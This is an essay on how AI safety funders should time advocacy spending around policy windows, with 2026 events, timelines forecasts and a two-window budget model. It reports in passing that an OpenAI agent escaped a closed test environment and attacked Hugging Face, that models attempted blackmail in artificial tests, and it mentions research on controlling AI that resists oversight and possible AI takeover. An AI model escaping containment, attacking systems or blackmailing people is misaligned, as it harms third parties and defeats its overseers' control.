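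He concedes that Mythos, along with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. The executive order that followed narrowly survived and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. He also admits that CeSIA tried to use the moment but was too slow. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos opened a window for cybersecurity, but people with proposals on other dangers could make little use of it.

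The July incident was closer to what they had warned about. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers and policymakers were calling for new rules almost at once, according to *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported the following day that the administration was watching the case.

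In *What should the EA community be doing now*, posted on 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote that the hack had opened the Overton window "again". He warned that it would close, as it had after ChatGPT, and that nobody knew how many more chances there would be. One reader replied that this was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another had seen many people on Reddit dismiss the incident as marketing, but noted that a Democrat and a Republican in the House were already promoting an AI Kill Switch Act.

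Leong was, in effect, describing a focusing event. The idea that AI might escape human control had been fairly respectable since 2023, but officials now had a particular case to investigate.

Their interest lasted longer than public interest in gun laws after a mass shooting, which usually fades within a month or so. On 3 August a House committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026). Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September, citing recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 30 September, ten weeks after the news broke, he chaired a hearing on "rogue AI".

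Altman declined to attend the hearing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, so the argument that had dominated 2025 was still influential. The day before, a legal group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction instead of damages. A court could force a decision, much as with the waterway charge in the 1970s.

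Hawley's question also shows how a proposal can come before the problem it addresses. In 2023 Muehlhauser had suggested clarifying developers' liability, and said a new framework should cover the risks from frontier models that carry out actions. At the time these risks were hypothetical. His post probably had little influence on Hawley's question, since making people pay for damage is a very old idea, but anyone who had spent the three years working out the details would have found senators interested.

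### The midterm elections

The next window opened on 3 November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The election date had been known for years, but the size of the victory was much harder to foresee. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written as the votes came in, Hashim (2026) expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely.

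Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, separates AI's role in the campaign from the election's effect on AI policy. Hashim similarly thought AI had determined few votes outside local contests, but that the winners would decide a great deal about AI. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That figure probably overstates their importance, because people asked about a subject by name tend to say it matters.

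*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in campaign money from AI interests through super PACs, groups that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Two of the pro-regulation groups tried to defeat eleven candidates, all of whom lost. This is limited evidence that the spending worked, since groups often pick opponents who are already in trouble. If each of the eleven had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all of them would lose about 31% of the time if the races were independent, and more often if races across the country moved together.

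The new Congress may also care about a different problem than safety funders do. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, objecting to higher utility bills, among other things. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes voters who wanted to protect their jobs and homes. A law on where data centres are built could pass easily and do nothing about an AI system that escapes its test environment. Trump can also still veto bills (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

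If a window opens when one of the streams changes and specific measures follow, federal policy on AI safety had at least two windows in under four years, one starting in the spring of 2023 and another in the summer of 2026. The election may have opened a third. Europe and California had their own. Treating the whole period as one long window would mean including 2025, when the White House and much of Congress were trying to remove rules. Four years is too short to estimate how often windows open, especially since AI was improving throughout. None of the federal windows had produced a comprehensive law by the election.

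### Research or advocacy

Critics within the AI safety field say funders prepared badly for these openings because they paid for research and neglected the politics stream. The head of CeSIA cites a count of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in American AI governance and would prefer one to three advocates per researcher. He argues that good proposals already exist and that governments ignore them because too few powerful people have ever discussed catastrophic risk seriously. He guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers never have.

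He notes that of 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. He also cites 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation, of which 518 contained "cyber", 15 "superintelligence" and one "takeover". Those counts include only exact matches. A reader found that about 7% of the submissions raised concerns about loss of control in some form, though few treated it as a threat to humanity's survival.

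His figures for Congress are more encouraging. Forty members had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number doubles about every five and a half months, but a rise from five to 40 in more than three years is only roughly one doubling a year. Either growth was very slow at first or the rate is wrong.

Persuading the rest would take many meetings. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, and that funders are wrong to reject a group for duplicating another's work. His best example of what advocacy can do is from Canada, where one employee of the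 campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of several parties to sign a statement and helped bring about parliamentary hearings.

He runs an organisation that does this work and advises readers to discount his view for that reason. A ratio is also weak evidence of a mistake, because one sound proposal can give many advocates something to promote, and some think-tank researchers spend much of their time briefing officials. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues cannot resolve the question, because it covered only issues that already had lobbyists.

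Funders have reasons to favor research over advocacy. Failed research usually wastes money, whereas failed advocacy can discredit a cause or help pass a bad law, which was also Muehlhauser's concern about sign uncertainty. CeSIA's head replies that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already poor. That is true, but the partisanship and the rules could still get worse. American law also bars foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying or paying for election campaigns. This explains some of the imbalance, though foundations can still give general support to charities that lobby within their own limits.

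Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving partly agrees with the critics. She has argued that many people research organisations might hire next would do more good by starting or joining groups that recruit and train others. That would move people from research into capacity building, but CeSIA's head wants advocacy added to her list. In 2023, Levine replied to Politico about nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy had too much influence in Washington. He said it funded many grantees who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. A funder that pays for fellows and think tanks can plausibly face both criticisms, because fellows and think-tank staff gain access to officials but are not free to campaign.

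The shortage of campaigners became obvious when money for elections arrived. Early in 2026 an industry-backed group, Leading the Future, had $100 million, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. Anthropic soon gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports. Leicht observes in *The Flood* that Anthropic had few established organisations to choose from that were free to campaign and run by credible political staff. He thinks the safety movement therefore put too much behind one political bet. If he is right, earlier grants to several such groups would have given donors more choice in 2026, even if none had won anything before then.

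A few weeks before the Hugging Face hack, the head of CeSIA argued against waiting for an accident to persuade officials. He predicted that no warning would be convincing enough in time, and said that an event changes policy only if people already understand what it means. The hack was more convincing than he expected, at least to some senators. But at their hearing, they were still debating basic questions of liability and whether any slowdown would help China. Advocates could have discussed these questions with them long before July.

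## Do the theories support betting on one brief window?

After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, people with opposing views on AI saw an opportunity to pass AI legislation. The Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped for light rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, because any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light rules.

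Kingdon's theory doesn't by itself justify putting most of a policy budget into campaigns for one federal law now and saving little for later, because he expected windows to recur. A donor who fears a catastrophe would need some further reason to bet this way, such as evidence that a second window will not come in time or will not matter.

### The case for the bet

The best such reason is a deadline. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers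 working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

If policy stops mattering at the end of 2027, a funder in December 2026 has about thirteen months left. If policy windows open at random, the chance of a new one in that time is about 42% if they average one every two years, and about 19% if they average one every five. Money unspent at the deadline would do this cause little good, so a funder who believes the forecast should spend quickly.

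A second reason is that a large change may set rules that last. Here punctuated-equilibrium theory does support the bet, since it predicts long quiet periods after a big change. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They infer that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would probably stay in force once passed, with no substantial federal law following soon. If the Senate had passed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, a funder with a reserve for state campaigns in 2027 would have had very little to spend it on.

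Campaigns may also need to reach a certain size before they have much chance of success. Suppose $10 million buys a 50% chance of passing a law, while $5 million buys only a 10% chance. A funder who spends $10 million on one window would pass 0.5 laws on average. Splitting the money evenly between two windows would pass only 0.2 on average, even if the second window were certain to open.

Leicht warns in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people trying to shape AI's effects may never get a better policy window than the present one. A disaster might not create one, because investigators may discover AI's part in it only after politicians have moved on. The Hugging Face hack was an exception, since people knew almost immediately that an AI agent had done it, but an engineered pandemic would probably be much harder to trace.

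Lock-in and the need for scale are decent reasons to take a promising window seriously, whatever one believes about AI timelines. But only the deadline limits the number of windows to one.

### Where the deadline comes from

The deadline depends on forecasts of AI progress, which changed considerably during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the rapid takeoff they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected other constraints to slow it further.

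By spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Under even the most aggressive August model, the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening.

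The November revision responded to strong evidence and may well be right, but Congress did nothing between August and November that made policy windows rarer or shorter. Someone who accepted everything Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones wrote but had no opinion about AI would have expected the same number of windows per decade in both months. The single-window premise is therefore at least as uncertain as the AI forecasts it depends on, and the two theories can't reduce that uncertainty.

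That uncertainty is large. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the METR report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical. If a new window opens every two years on average, a funder with thirteen months left has a 42% chance of seeing one, compared with 78% for a funder with three years left.

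Policy could also remain useful after superhuman AI researchers arrive, since governments might still control chips or decide where companies may use the new systems. But a law takes time to pass and more time to enforce, so the last useful window could close well before the technology arrives. Lifland and colleagues do not estimate how long policy would remain useful or how early the window might close.

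Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they want one, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments agreed to this, the deadline would come later, and there might be time for several more windows. This gives the bettor a respectable argument, because an early win would be worth more than its direct effects. But the argument applies only to policies that actually slow AI down, which even an excellent law on reporting incidents might not do.

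A short deadline also makes it more likely that no window opens in time. If windows open once every two years on average, the chance of none in three years is about 22%. If they open once every five years, it is about 55%. A funder who expects to have only three years should therefore at least compare campaigns with work that doesn't depend on legislators, such as technical safety research.

### What the appeals to urgency recommend

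Several people have used the language of windows to argue for urgent work on AI. Most of them were not recommending the bet.

Coefficient Giving's October 2025 appeal describes a "narrow window of opportunity", and its reasons all concern donors. Many grantees, for example, want only a minority of their money from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor can unlock roughly one more. Philanthropists also spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. The window may look political because the appeal mentions it straight after reporting that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse and that other models had attempted blackmail in artificial tests.

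The appeal's only remark close to Kingdon's politics stream is that AI progress had increased the political appetite for advocacy, which had produced promising new projects. That would be some reason to fund advocates in 2025, but not a reason to expect the appetite to disappear.

A funding window of this kind closes when other donors arrive, whatever Congress does. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Alexander Berger about this prospect. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even a small part could fund many of the grants that donors were overlooking in 2025. This plausibly made giving early good advice, and would have done so even if legislators had shown no interest in AI.

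The appeal's examples of past success were mostly things that last, including tests for dangerous abilities, public data on AI progress, and research groups. One of the groups was Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36 million in November 2025 and could not have timed the grant for the Hugging Face hack the following July. After the hack, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers.

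In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm makes a political argument and cites Kingdon for it. Campaigners on most issues can lose, regroup and try again over many years, because the danger stays about the same. AI may go from fairly limited to very dangerous within a few years, which would leave governments less time to act. This repeats the deadline argument, but with more than one window, since gabsherm expects "the handful of policy windows" in that time to matter unusually much.

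In these examples, proposals were ready before the crisis. The American bank rescue of 2008 started from a three-page Treasury draft that was already months old. Parts of the PATRIOT Act came from surveillance proposals that had lacked enough support before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on them.

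The cybersecurity case is the most useful for estimating how many chances advocates get. The government implemented about 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years, so one report informed many decisions, not just the one that followed the hack. All three cases are weaker evidence about outside advocates, as gabsherm concedes, because the proposals became law through relationships inside government. A foundation can't easily buy that kind of access, even if it can pay for good proposals.

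*Radical Optionality* comes closest to saying there is one window. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. If governments start only once the dangers are obvious, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." They mean the period in which a measured response is still possible, so their window is more like a deadline than anything Kingdon describes.

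From this they reach almost the opposite conclusion to someone betting on one brief window. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend nearly unlimited money on the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, tests of new models and better pay for government experts. They estimate that one abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

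Winter and Bullock are willing to accept a 95% chance of wasting the money, which makes sense for a government with a vast budget, but much less for a foundation that has to refuse one good grant to make another. Their plan also needs years of preparation, and someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could reply that those years are no longer available. Winter and Bullock accept in their essay that an imminent danger could require real regulation. The essay appeared in April 2026, seven months before the AI Futures Project's revision.

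### A model of two windows

How much the number of windows should affect a budget depends on whether what a funder buys for one window is still useful in the next. A simple model illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, because nobody has measured how often AI policy windows open.

Windows open at random, at a constant average rate, until a deadline, and the funder does not know when the first will come. The funder spends a share *s* of a fixed budget before the first window and saves the rest for a second. Success in a window rises with the square root of the capacity on hand, so quadrupling capacity only doubles success.

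Let *m* be the average number of windows before the deadline. Given that there is a first, the chance *q* of another in time is the chance of at least two windows divided by the chance of at least one:

q = (1 − e⁻ᵐ − m·e⁻ᵐ) ÷ (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

With one window every five years and three years left, *m* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.122 ÷ 0.451, or 27%.

If nothing bought for the first window survives to the second, total expected success is:

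√s + q·√(1 − s)

On this scale, 1 is what the whole budget would achieve if spent in a single window. The total is highest when *s* = 1 ÷ (1 + q²), because the last dollar spent early then adds as much as the last dollar saved.

| Average time between windows | Years left | Chance of a second window, given a first | Best share to spend before the first if nothing survives | Spend everything early if more than this survives |
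|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 years | 3 | 27% | 93% | 6% |
| 2 years | 3 | 57% | 75% | 21% |
| 2 years | 10 | 97% | 52% | 37% |

The single-window premise matters in the fourth column. Advertisements for a bill and lobbying contracts that end with the vote are worth almost nothing afterwards. A funder buying them should spend nearly all the money on the first window if a second is unlikely, but only about half if a second is almost certain.

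The last column assumes that a fraction *d* of the early capacity remains for the second window, which makes expected success √s + q·√(1 − s + d·s). Early spending then helps in both windows. If *d* is above (3 − √5) ÷ 2, or about 38%, the funder should spend everything early even if a second window is certain.

So a funder can spend early on durable capacity without believing that there will be only one window. To justify spending most of the budget on one-off campaigns, however, the funder would need to believe that or something close to it.

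In this model, a funder who gets the split somewhat wrong doesn't lose much. If nothing survives, spending 75% early and saving 25% gets within 4% of the best possible result in all three rows. Spending everything on the first window loses only about 3% in the top row, but 28% in the bottom one. The 75/25 split is therefore safer for a funder who has little idea which row is closest to the truth.

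### More windows, and one that is already open

The model covers only two windows, so it fits the bottom row poorly. A window every two years would bring five in ten years, on average. If five were certain and no capacity survived between them, the funder should spend a fifth of the budget on each. Spending everything before the first would be right only if about 73% of the capacity survived from each window to the next, a much higher threshold than 38%.

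The answer also depends on whether the first window is already open. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected deadlock until the midterms and a window after them, and a funder in December 2026 could reasonably think it had arrived. If so, all the remaining time is available for a second window. The chances of one rise from 27%, 57% and 97% to 45%, 78% and 99%, and the best share of the budget to spend early falls to 83%, 62% and 50%. An open window therefore makes a one-off campaign possible but somewhat weakens the argument for spending the whole budget on it.

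### Opponents and bad laws

A first push can also provoke opponents, as Leicht believes happened after 2023. By 2026 the industry side had a powerful network. Gage lists contributions of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that AI campaign groups struggled to turn money into victories. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But many Republicans would have lost in such a Democratic year anyway, so these losses are fairly weak evidence of how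 the groups would do as opponents in a fight over a bill.

Accounting for opposition makes saving less attractive in the model. If opposition to a campaign in the first window halved the success of any effort in the second, saved money would be worth less, and the best early share in the middle row would rise from 75% to about 92%. Total expected success would fall from 1.15 to 1.04. The funder may do better with early work that provokes less opposition, such as training people, if it is nearly as useful.

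The risk of passing bad laws is a stronger reason to hold money back. Bostrom (2026) argues that it could be best to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If he is right, a campaign could win a pause at the wrong time and leave people worse off.

A good law can also go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months after the bill passed the legislature, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system. Changing the threshold would have required another bill. They would prefer to let an agency update such definitions. Bullock (2026) admits that this also carries a risk, because regulators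 who are given a power may imagine problems that call for it.

The PATRIOT Act shows how long a rushed decision can last. Congress set some of its surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but kept renewing them until 2020. Supporters would call that a success. For a funder unsure whether its proposal would help or harm, it means that being well prepared for a crisis is only as useful as the proposal it helps to pass.

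The model can include harmful laws. If a quarter of the laws won in the first window each do as much harm as a good law does good, the average law is worth half as much as a good one. If research has also shown which laws to avoid by the time of the second window, the best early share in the middle row falls from 75% to about 43%. This is a larger change than any plausible correction for opponents, and it is the main reason to doubt an all-out campaign for a law that nobody has examined properly. It also supports paying for the research early, because the findings are needed before the second window opens.

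Keeping some money in reserve also helps with defence. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported Democrats' fears that Republicans would push through their own AI bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. An advocacy group that had committed all its money to a campaign starting in January could have done little about a vote in December.

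### Staff who leave

The case for durable capacity depends on the capacity lasting, which staff turnover can prevent. If 15% of a group's trained staff leave every year and nobody replaces them, about 44% remain after five years, still above the 38% threshold for two certain windows. If 30% leave every year, the group falls below that threshold in under three years.

Government teams may find it hardest to keep staff. Berger told Smith that the AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries have had trouble doing so. Winter and Bullock note that private companies can pay many times a government salary. Even Britain's institute, which has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends far less than they think it should. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts that the government could call on in an emergency. This would keep some capacity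 available without the government having to match AI companies' pay every year.

Someone who leaves a think tank for a ministry may become more useful to the funder's cause, and Berger hopes that regulators will eventually hire people from groups like Redwood. Others will join AI companies and come to see the issue differently. No funder has published figures showing how much of its AI policy capacity remains after five years, even though in the model that number matters more than the number of windows.

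### Returns on savings, and other people's money

If a funder's savings doubled through investment before the second window, the best early share in the middle row would fall from 75% to 61%.

A much more detailed model suggests that this is usually not reason enough to wait. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined one funder controlling all the money for AI risk and dividing it between research and influence over AI development. Both can lose value over time, and influence becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. They concluded that the field should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. At the time, it was spending at most 3%.

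The highest rate was for a scenario in which advanced AI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. Even then, a funder who spent 35% of the remaining money each year would have 27% left after three years, ignoring returns. They stress that their results depend on many guesses, and they modelled the arrival of AI, not policy windows. Still, even assuming short timelines and a hard problem, the best plan in their model was to spend fast over several years instead of all at once.

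Cook and Corlouer also modelled success as an S-shaped curve, in which small efforts achieve little until they reach a certain size. This favoured an immediate bet for rich funders, but a funder with less money did better to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

They found a lot of value in a "fire alarm", a short warning period before advanced AI arrives. When a funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the results were 36% better than with no alarm. That supports keeping a modest reserve, if someone has already planned how to spend it.

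Reserves can disappear, however. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's crucial funders eighteen days before the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy. The next wave of money may be fragile too, since much of it will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web warns that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny just when it was most needed. How much the loss would matter depends on why shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, the deadline would probably be further away and the money less urgently needed. A fall caused by an accident or a shortage of credit would be worse, because the danger could keep growing while its critics ran out of funds.

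A funder that expects other donors to arrive later has another reason to give now. In the model, the funder should spend its whole budget on the first window if new donors will contribute nothing to that window and at least as much as the funder's budget to the second. This holds even if the second window is certain to open and nothing bought for the first lasts until then.
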